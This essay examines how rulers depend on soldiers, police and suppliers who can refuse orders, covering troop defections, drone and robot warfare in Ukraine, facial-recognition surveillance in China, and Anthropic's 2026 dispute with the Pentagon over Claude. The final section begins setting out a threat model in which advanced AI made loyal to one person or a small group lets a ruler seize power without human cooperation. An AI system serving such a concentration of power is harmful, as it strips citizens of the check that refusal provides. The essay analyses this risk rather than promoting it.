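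Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, differs slightly. The plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, but his supporters spread false reports that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off the attack at the last moment. Some officers, including members of the KGB's commando unit, later said they had refused orders. But most of the soldiers in Moscow never had to choose, because the plotters' fear of a refusal was enough to stop the attack.

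South Korean soldiers had to decide quickly how far to obey when President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. Yoon accused the opposition of anti-state activities and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to overrule him. Soldiers broke windows to get in but hesitated to use more force, according to Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders*, and some let lawmakers climb over the walls. At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members met and voted to end martial law.

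Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?* attributes the failure of Yoon's martial law to the officers in the field. Helicopters carrying special forces arrived about 40 minutes late, soldiers from the Capital Defense Command did not cross a bridge leading to the Assembly, and the special forces were slow to carry out Yoon's order to drag lawmakers out. The generals, by contrast, tried to carry out most of his orders. The article suggests that the field commanders, who were about ten years younger, may have taken democracy more for granted. Civilians also gave lawmakers more time by blocking armoured vehicles with their bodies, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that the Constitutional Court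 removed Yoon from office in April 2025 and that another court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026.

Stalling is safer than refusing, because an officer who was slow can later claim loyalty to whichever side won. Stalling worked in Seoul because the Assembly needed less than three hours to meet and vote. In Beijing the government had more than two weeks between Xu's refusal and the final assault, plenty of time to find officers who would obey.

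### Defection and the success of protest movements

Four famous cases cannot show how often refusal brings down a government. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They counted a campaign as a success if it reached its goal within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They counted defections only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, not when a few individuals deserted.

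Defections of this kind occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half won without them. Even so, Stephan and Chenoweth report that defections made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed, a figure that compares odds, not probabilities. Suppose that, leaving partial successes aside, a campaign without defections succeeds once for every two times it fails. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 46 successes for every two failures, so the chance of success rises from 33 to 96 per cent, almost three times as high. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns. In violent campaigns, defections made no statistically significant difference.

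Soldiers may also defect because a government is already falling. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign only in its peak year and acknowledge that they cannot establish cause without information on timing. Singh's theory predicts that soldiers will abandon a government they expect to lose, which makes this problem more serious. Defection is probably both a cause and a result of a government's collapse. In Petrograd, the first mutineers did much to bring about the collapse, and many of those who joined later were reacting to it.

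Researchers also disagree about whether nonviolent campaigns work better than violent ones. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced Stephan and Chenoweth's results but discussed how researchers might have overlooked some campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth had warned that their data left out movements crushed at an early stage. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, argued that some results were misreported and that others changed under small, reasonable adjustments to the method. They concluded that the data give no clear reason to think nonviolent campaigns are much more effective. Stephan and Chenoweth called the evidence "surprisingly strong" in the title of an August 2026 paper listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page. This dispute is mainly about whether protesters should avoid violence, so settling it would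 not show how much defections matter.

Nonviolent campaigns seem to succeed less often than they used to. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, found that their success rate fell from 65 per cent in the 1990s to less than 34 per cent after 2010. Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization*, a report on a 2025 meeting of activists and scholars, described a sharp decline in the success of nonviolent democracy movements. Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* page puts the failure rate of mass movements demanding democracy at about 90 per cent since 2010. This is much higher than the failure rate implied by Chenoweth's figure, perhaps because it excludes campaigns with other goals.

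Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of a country's population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010, and organisers relied too much on marches and too little on strikes. Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, adds that elected leaders with authoritarian ambitions increasingly use regulations and pre-emptive repression against civil society. If a government can stop a crowd from forming, it does not have to rely on soldiers being willing to shoot at it.

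### Foreign guards, slave soldiers and rival armies

Rulers have long tried to find soldiers who would not sympathise with their subjects. Foreigners were an obvious choice because they had no relatives in the crowd and depended on the ruler for their pay. In July 1789, many of the French Guards, a royal regiment in Paris, joined the crowds and helped capture the Bastille. When an armed crowd attacked the royal palace in August 1792, the king's Swiss Guards stayed and fought, but there were only about 900 of them. Most died, and the monarchy fell. Foreign recruits served the king of Bahrain better in 2011. The king is a Sunni Muslim ruling a mostly Shia population, and his police included many Sunnis from abroad. With help from Saudi troops, his government crushed a largely peaceful protest movement.

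Slave soldiers had even fewer local ties, at least at first, but this did not keep them loyal. In 861 Turkish officers murdered the Abbasid caliph al-Mutawakkil, who was trying to reduce their power. Over the next nine years, Turkish soldiers killed or forced out three more caliphs. As with the Ottoman janissaries, the ruler had no other force that could easily stop them.

Many modern rulers therefore keep a second armed force to watch the first. In Singh's terms, this makes a coup harder to coordinate, because army officers also have to guess what the rival force will do. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) found that such forces make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating one raises the risk of an attempt in the following year. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah gave a separate guard regiment better equipment than the army. Army officers gave this as one of their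 reasons for overthrowing him in 1966.

Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, built up a militia called the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from his own army. During mass protests in April 2019, the militia's commander joined the generals in removing him. But the militia had not sided with the protesters. That June its men led an attack on a protest camp in the capital that killed more than 100 people, and in 2023 the militia went to war with the army.

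### Armies that obeyed

Refusal is a check on rulers, but people cannot rely on it. Peace Science Digest reports that 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 have faced some lethal violence, up from 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006. Between 1955 and 2013, 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns faced mass killings. In South Korea, the army obeyed orders in May 1980, and paratroopers killed well over a hundred civilians in the city of Gwangju, though officers in the same army stalled in 2024. Chun Doo-hwan, the general behind the 1980 crackdown, ruled until 1988.

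Even widespread defection may not bring down a ruler. Tens of thousands of Syrian soldiers deserted after President Bashar al-Assad ordered the army to put down peaceful protests in 2011. But he had filled his best units with members of his own religious minority, the Alawites, who feared what would happen to them if he fell. Most of those units stayed loyal, and with help from Iran and Russia they kept him in power until December 2024.

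## Robots in Ukraine and AI surveillance in China

A machine can't refuse an order to fire, so a ruler who replaced his soldiers and police with machines would no longer depend on people's obedience. The war in Ukraine and policing in China offer the best evidence of how close any government is to this. So far machines have taken over some dangerous or tedious work in both countries, but their governments still need a great many people.

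### The assault near Lyptsi

On 20 December 2024 a spokesman for Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said on television that the brigade had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without infantry. He said dozens of unmanned vehicles took part, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) noted the same day that he had not specified the date of the attack or the positions destroyed.

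The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) gives a fuller account, based on interviews with officers who took part. The brigade's commander gave his drone units a week to organise the attack, and one of their advisers expected it to fail. They rehearsed three times and moved the drones to their starting points 48 hours in advance. The attack took an hour or two and involved about 30 drones, including ground robots with machine guns and flying drones that dropped munitions or exploded on impact. Russian jamming stopped none of them, though one ground robot got stuck in the mud.

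Just under 100 soldiers, about three for every drone, worked on the operation as pilots, planners, logisticians and support staff. Each drone had its own pilot, because the brigade did not use technology that lets one person direct a swarm. Infantry then moved in and secured the position, which Ukraine still held two months later.

In *War by Other Means*, an essay on how robots change the basis of state power, Severini (2026) leaves out the infantry and describes the robots setting up a defensive perimeter by themselves. The omission matters because an army whose robots can clear a trench but not hold it still needs infantry.

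### Ground robots and drones in 2026

Ukraine's ground robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The August figure is about 800 missions a day, along a front of roughly 1,200 kilometres. Most robots carried supplies or evacuated the wounded. Soldiers have also used remotely controlled robots in dozens of assaults.

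Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 ground robots in the first seven months of the year, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. Robots carried out about 86,000 missions in those months, about four per robot ordered. Manufacturers had probably not delivered all the ordered robots yet, but the low ratio may also mean that many don't last long.

Flying drones are far more numerous. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who reported that drones caused most daily casualties and that drones and artillery made it dangerous to move within 20 to 25 kilometres of the front. Artillery still mattered, especially in fog, wind and rain, when drones work badly.

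Russia uses ground robots too, but nobody knows how many it has lost. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 in 2026, even though its General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*).

The most ambitious use of robots so far was Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive near the town of Lyman between March and October 2026. In EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026), a battalion commander estimated that robots handled about 80 per cent of front-line logistics for the Third Army Corps, which led the operation. The corps said it had regained 277 square kilometres, but Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power*, put the gain at about 88 square kilometres (34 square miles). Axe also described a bomber drone carrying a ground robot into action,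 apparently the first air assault in which no humans took part.

Even this operation needed soldiers. Robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but infantry rode in on armoured trucks and held the ground, as Axe explained in *Armored assaults aren't dead* (2026). Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War thought the vehicles got through because Ukraine had first suppressed Russia's drones, according to Zoria in *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (2026).

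In early November, Russian sources reported that Ukraine had sent 28 armed robots, without soldiers, against Russian lines near Lyman. Some carried grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Russian drones stopped them. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) thought the failure would not matter much, because Ukraine was building ground robots by the tens of thousands and the next 28 might succeed. The loss of 28 infantrymen would be much harder for a commander to accept.

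### Remote control and autonomy

Most of these machines are remote-controlled, so they keep soldiers away from danger but still need them as operators. Both armies jam the radio links, so both have connected some drones to their pilots with long fibre-optic cables, which limit the drones' range and movement.

AI is beginning to drive ground robots in Ukraine. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. Soldiers had mapped the route beforehand, so the crew could watch for mines and Russian drones instead of driving. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports a longer operation, which the system's maker called the first of its kind in the world.

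This kind of autonomy could greatly reduce the number of pilots an army needs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 supply runs a day take five hours each. If a pilot has to steer every robot, the runs take 4,000 hours of work a day, which requires 500 pilots on eight-hour shifts. If one person can supervise five robots at once, 100 people are enough. The army would still need just as many mechanics to repair the robots and workers to build them.

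A human still decides whether a self-driving robot attacks, so the robot is not an autonomous weapon. Severini reports that both sides have also used fully autonomous drones, which have killed people, but that full autonomy has only begun to affect strategy. Nearly all the evidence from Ukraine about robots in war therefore concerns machines under human control.

### The people Ukraine still needs

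Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that in some sectors at most 12 soldiers hold five to ten kilometres of front. This doesn't show that robots have made more soldiers unnecessary, because Ukraine's army is short of them. Many front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their intended strength, and some have 30 per cent. In January 2026 the defence minister said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about 2 million men were evading mobilisation. Analysts put the army's shortfall at 300,000.

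Ukraine's shortage of troops persisted as the number of robots grew. In October, commanders and analysts said Ukraine had too few troops to exploit the advantages that drones had given it, according to Kullab (2026) in *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters*. A deputy battalion commander told her that his unit barely had enough people to hold its sector. In August, the head of the president's office said Ukraine had to mobilise at least 30,000 people a month, according to Farrell (2026) in *Ukraine must mobilize at least 30,000 people per month, Budanov says*. Farrell also reports that attacks on draft officers had become more frequent.

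Work behind the front is also dangerous. Kofman observed that Ukrainian casualties had shifted from infantry towards drone operators and supply troops, partly because so few infantry were left at the front and partly because Russian units hunt drone crews. Neither government publishes full figures for its losses. Western intelligence officials estimated in September that Russia was losing 6,000 more soldiers a month than it recruited, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Military Recruitment Plummets 10% in August Despite Record Payouts*.

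Andreski's military participation ratio leaves out many of the people this kind of war depends on. It includes a drone pilot in uniform, but not the civilian who assembles the drone, the programmer who updates its software or the volunteer who raises money for it. The ratio could therefore fall while a government's dependence on cooperation stayed the same or grew.

Ukraine and Russia are still bargaining for soldiers, mostly with money. In June 2026 Ukraine announced better pay and fixed terms of service followed by six months away from duty (The Irish Times, *Ukraine’s army reforms aim to tackle chronic manpower shortage and exhaustion*, 2026). Russia offers record bonuses to men who sign a contract. A bonus paid on signing largely avoids the commitment problem in Ticchi and Vindigni's model, because the recruit doesn't have to trust the government to pay him after the war. This may help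 explain how Russia has raised a large army without offering political rights, although its recruitment fell by 10 per cent in 2026.

### Smith's forecast

The economics writer Noah Smith predicted a much more drastic change in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, an article he dates to 2013. He argued that guns had ended the rule of warrior nobles because a farmer could learn to use one in two weeks. Military success then depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people, which gave them power. Even Stalin and Mao, he wrote, had to win hearts and minds.

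Smith thought this would end once autonomous drones became cheaper than infantry at any scale. The owners of robot armies, whom he called "Robot Lords", could then ignore public opinion permanently. He worried most about a future in which robots also did most of the work. The rich would no longer need the poor as workers or fear them as rebels, and would therefore have little reason to pay taxes to support them. He compared this to countries that live off oil and spend heavily to keep their people from rebelling.

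In 2025, Smith called his prediction "utterly vindicated" in his newsletter, Noahpinion. He was right, and many of his critics were wrong, about how far drones would dominate the battlefield. But he had predicted that autonomous drones would replace infantry, and he acknowledged in the same assessment that humans still piloted the drones. His political prediction also remains untested in Ukraine, where the government still needs soldiers and still responds to protest. In July 2025, it passed a law that weakened two anti-corruption agencies. Thousands of people demonstrated, the European Union objected, and parliament restored the agencies' independence within ten days.

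Smith's history is also weaker than his military forecast. Pikes and bows had begun to displace knights before handguns did, and for centuries neither European musketeers nor the armed farmers of Tokugawa Japan gained a say in national government. If guns alone did not bring most people political power, replacing guns need not take it away. But this is only partly reassuring, because Smith's fear that rulers will no longer need people to fight or work doesn't depend on his being right about muskets.

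### The case that drones help the weak

The opposing view is that drones are closer to Orwell's musket than to his atom bomb. A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, and people can assemble one at home from commercial parts. Livingstone describes Ukraine's use of drones as the strategy of a smaller nation against a much larger enemy. Drones have helped rebels too. The Syrian forces that overthrew Assad used attack drones they had made themselves, and rebels in Myanmar used cheap drones to overrun army bases.

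Drones also make skilled people more valuable. An officer who advised the units at Lyptsi told The Counteroffensive that the units cared about ability, not rank, and that a random soldier might do better work than a senior officer. People with these skills are harder to replace than riflemen. They could become an organised class that a ruler has to consult, though they might not demand rights for anyone else.

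Governments can respond to these advantages, as Orwell expected. Myanmar's army bought drones and jamming equipment, much of it from China, and from 2024 recaptured some of the towns it had lost. Rebels also depend on imported motors, batteries and chips, which a few large manufacturers or governments could withhold.

Smith and his opponents may be describing different stages of the same technology. As long as every drone needs a pilot, anyone who can recruit and train pilots can use drones effectively. If drones can find and attack targets without pilots, the side that can afford the most drones has a much larger advantage, and that side will usually be a government.

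The most useful evidence would be the total number of people needed to hold a kilometre of front or control a city, including pilots, mechanics and factory workers. Smith's theory predicts that this number will fall steeply, and that governments will then offer soldiers and taxpayers less. If his opponents are right, the number should stay high, and rebels with drones should keep winning after governments have bought their own drones and jammers. It would be strong evidence for Smith if a government used autonomous weapons to crush an uprising after its soldiers had refused to fire, but none has done so yet.

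### Facial recognition and protest in China

A government can also use AI to stop people from organising an uprising. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition had helped Chinese officials do this. They used news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and a database of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of these contracts, police and other security agencies hired facial-recognition companies. In 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

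Officials bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a district below the province level, rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes it hard to measure whether the technology works, because officials bought the most of it where they expected the most trouble.

The team dealt with this by using the weather. Some conditions make people more likely to gather, and officials can't control them. An algorithm picked the most useful predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. The team then asked whether favourable weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition. Leaving out adjustments for place, time and income, their main estimate is

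$$U = 0.918\,W - 0.008\,A - 0.227\,WA$$

where *U* is unrest, *W* is how far the weather favours it, and *A* is the amount of facial recognition the security agencies have bought, all measured in standard deviations from the average. If *W* is 1 and *A* is 0, unrest is 0.92 standard deviations above average. If *A* is also 1, it is 0.68 above average, or about a quarter less.

The effect was more than twice as large where the police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies also made no clear difference, which suggests that the results did not simply come from better-run or more modern local governments.

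In average weather, where *W* is 0, one standard deviation more facial recognition goes with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, so these estimates do not mean that the technology reduced unrest by a quarter overall. It seems to have dampened surges of unrest without much changing the usual level. Its effect could have been larger, since officials bought it where they expected unrest, but the weather method can't show that. The main estimate is also imprecise and is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, although the estimates that control for population are.

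About 45 per cent of the recorded events were threats, such as threats to boycott, so the results cover more than street protests. Beraja and colleagues argue that censors mostly tolerate news of local unrest, and they found similar levels of unrest in reports from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. They also caution that China's political stability does not rest mainly on AI.

Later events support that caution. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against strict COVID-19 controls, and a few called for President Xi Jinping to resign. Police used phone data and cameras to track down participants, but surveillance had not stopped the crowds from forming. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks, partly because the virus was already spreading out of control. Freedom House, an American group that monitors democracy, recorded more protests in China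 in 2025 than in 2024, many of them by unpaid workers and buyers of unfinished homes. Most were small and local. Surveillance may be better at keeping protests from joining up than at preventing them, though the number that would have happened without it can't be inferred from these counts.

### How many police surveillance needs

Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the best evidence that AI reduces the number of people a government needs to control its population. But the finding covers only new recruits, not the total size of the police, and a department might hire fewer officers for a year or two because it had spent its budget on software.

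By contrast, Xinjiang, the region with the most intense surveillance, sought more security staff while expanding its use of technology. The government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims there, and police used a computer system that combined camera footage, phone data and personal records to flag people as suspicious. Over the same period, the authorities advertised about 100,000 security jobs in a single year and sent more than a million officials to stay in people's homes. The main analysis by Beraja and colleagues covers only part of this surveillance because it excludes contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of Xinjiang's contracts.

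The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance relies more on organised people than on technology. He estimates from local records that roughly 1 per cent of the population, or over 10 million people, may work as informants. An informant may hear someone planning a protest before a camera can identify him there. Pei's estimate is uncertain because the records are patchy, and many informants probably report very little, but a police state on this scale still needs millions of people to cooperate.

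AI could spread to other police forces more easily than this network of informants. Beraja and colleagues found that in the two years after their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, companies produced about ten more software products, many of them for commercial customers. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Foreign rulers can buy their software, as earlier rulers bought tanks, but they can't import the party branches and neighbourhood committees that help Chinese police act on its results.

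Facial recognition may do more to keep soldiers and police from refusing orders than to reduce the number of police. The soldiers who mutinied in Petrograd had been ordered to shoot at people in front of them. An order to match a face to a name, or to visit that person at home the next day with a warning, is much easier to obey. If enough people then stay away from the next protest, the government doesn't have to order soldiers to fire on it.

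## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the power of suppliers

A company that makes military software can refuse to supply it, even though the software itself can't mutiny as the soldiers in Petrograd did. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model, Claude, for two purposes. The government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor, and by October the military had replaced Claude.

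### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but its terms prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon worked under such terms for about two years. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

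That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials can legally buy many people's location records, but before AI, they needed a huge staff to build a profile of each person from them.

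On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, gave Amodei three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

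Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the Pentagon reached a replacement deal with OpenAI the same day.

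Anthropic responded that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position and that it would go to court. But it did not withhold its support while the military still relied on Claude, which would have been its strongest bargaining tool. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition and wrote that operational decisions belonged to the military, not to any private company. Trump had also threatened the company with criminal consequences if it did not help.

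### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in both California and Washington on 9 March. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that it could not. Once the military has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see how officers use it. This also meant that Anthropic's two restrictions were only contractual promises, which it could not enforce technically.

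The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin was not persuaded, and ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington took a different view under the other law. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and one, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September those two judges outvoted the third and held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude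 Supply Label* (2026)).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott.

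### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

Before its removal, Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, software run by Palantir that sorts intelligence and helps officers plan strikes. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement. Hiebert cites reports in the Wall Street Journal and Axios that American forces were using Claude within hours of the announcement to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate battles.

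Claude's role in particular strikes is disputed. Amnesty International says an American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed 156 people, including 120 children. Amodei said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any part. He also said that a human makes the final decision, so this use would not have broken Anthropic's rules. The military also says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

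The value of human judgment depends partly on how much time people have to use it. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had split the approvals evenly and worked without a break, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, while five officers would have had about seven minutes each. Anthropic's rule against fully autonomous weapons requires a human decision but sets no minimum number of people, so a government could follow it while removing most of the staff who might object to a strike.

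OpenAI's national security chief said the Pentagon could not build the company's models into weapons because, under their deal, it could reach them only through the cloud. This technical limit would not stop officers from using a model in a data centre to choose targets and then sending the list to a drone.

### Google and SpaceX

Google originally developed Maven but decided not to renew its contract in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested. The project continued without Google and, according to Severini, grew from a $70 million contract, of which $9 million was for Google, into a $1.5 billion programme in which Palantir's share was nearly $800 million. Google also promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025. By October 2026, it was one of the companies expanding their work for the Pentagon as Anthropic left, according to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽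 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

SpaceX has more control over how armies use its technology, because it runs the Starlink satellite internet service instead of handing over a finished product. In 2022 its chief executive, Elon Musk, refused to provide coverage off Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russia's fleet. Ukraine's army depended on Starlink and had no comparable network. Severini adds that during the Iran war, SpaceX and the Pentagon argued over which subscription the military needed to control its unmanned weapons, and the cost of each drone doubled.

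### Severini's new social contract

Severini argues that such disputes are early signs of power moving from citizens to firms. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's idea that people lend a ruler their combined strength in return for order. They can withdraw that strength by dodging the draft, deserting or mutinying. A government that fights with robots no longer faces this risk, but it needs the companies that design, build and maintain the robots.

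Severini thinks this dependence grows over time. Once officers use a company's software to plan operations, they need the company's engineers to adapt and repair it, and eventually few people in government understand it well enough to check it. He thinks international competition may favour states that give these companies a larger share of power, much as earlier states bargained with the people who fought for them. So far, though, the companies have mostly bargained over money, the ownership of software and how customers may use it, which is far less than a share in government.

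The Anthropic dispute provides some support for his argument. The Pentagon planned to remove Claude by the end of August but took about two months longer, because it had built Claude into several systems. The government also still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cybersecurity.

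But the military did replace Claude in well under a year. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*). By September it was close to moving all its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). He had an interest in saying so, since Palantir would not want its customers to think it depended on one supplier.

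### The government's power over suppliers

The government's main advantage was that it had other suppliers. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 50% chance of refusing a particular demand, whatever the others do. A government with one possible supplier would be refused half the time, but if it had four, all of them would refuse only one time in 16. The companies would have much more power if they refused together. Severini concedes that they do not coordinate yet, and competition law makes it risky to try. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but their employers still worked for the Pentagon.

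Governments can also punish a company through its other customers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Its valuation still rose, but Lin had suspended the measures within a month, so the rise does not show that the company could have withstood them. Export controls can similarly cut off a company's foreign customers.

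Other companies may be more reluctant to refuse as a result. The trade association CCIA complained that the appeals court had expanded what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors more uncertain (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

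Severini considers nationalisation, the government's most extreme option, an illusion. He argues that the value of these companies lies in their ability to keep innovating, not in their equipment or patents, and that many of Anthropic's staff would leave for a rival if the government took over. This argument is persuasive for a country racing to have the best AI, but less so for a ruler who mainly wants to control his own population, because a seized model will keep working after the people who built it have gone. The ruler would need enough engineers to run the model, but not necessarily enough to develop the next one.

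The colonels who raised armies for early modern rulers had a stronger position than Anthropic, because they commanded the soldiers they supplied.

### Companies and elected governments

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said the president and the American people should decide, not "unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and another executive might refuse the military for worse reasons, such as protecting sales to a foreign government. It would be hard to run a military under civilian control if each supplier could choose which wars to support.

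Amodei's main answer is that he never asked for such a choice. He objected to two kinds of use, not to particular operations, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Michael disputed this, saying Anthropic had wanted officers to call it for permission before making an exception to its rules. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage rules.

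An election also does not settle what a government may do with AI. If a contract allows "all lawful uses", the president's own lawyers are usually the first to judge what is lawful, often in secret. Mass surveillance could also help a government intimidate its opponents, making the government harder to vote out. A company that refuses such terms can draw public attention to the issue and give courts and legislators time to act. A law passed by Congress would be a better safeguard, because it would bind every supplier and voters could hold the legislators who passed it to account.

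The more a company's refusal restrains a government, the less democratic that refusal is. As long as the Pentagon can turn to OpenAI, Google or xAI, Anthropic is only declining work, as any business may, and its refusal restrains the government very little. A company with exclusive access to the best AI could stop a president from spying on his opponents, but it could also block a policy that most voters had chosen.

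## The argument that AI frees rulers from needing people

Anthropic's refusal did little to restrain the Pentagon, because other companies could supply similar software. A refusal by an army is much harder to get around, since no ruler can quickly replace hundreds of thousands of soldiers. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this difficulty. Their argument runs as follows:

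1. Every ruler, even a dictator, depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI and robots could do the work of all these people.
3. Someone could make the machines loyal to one person or a small group.
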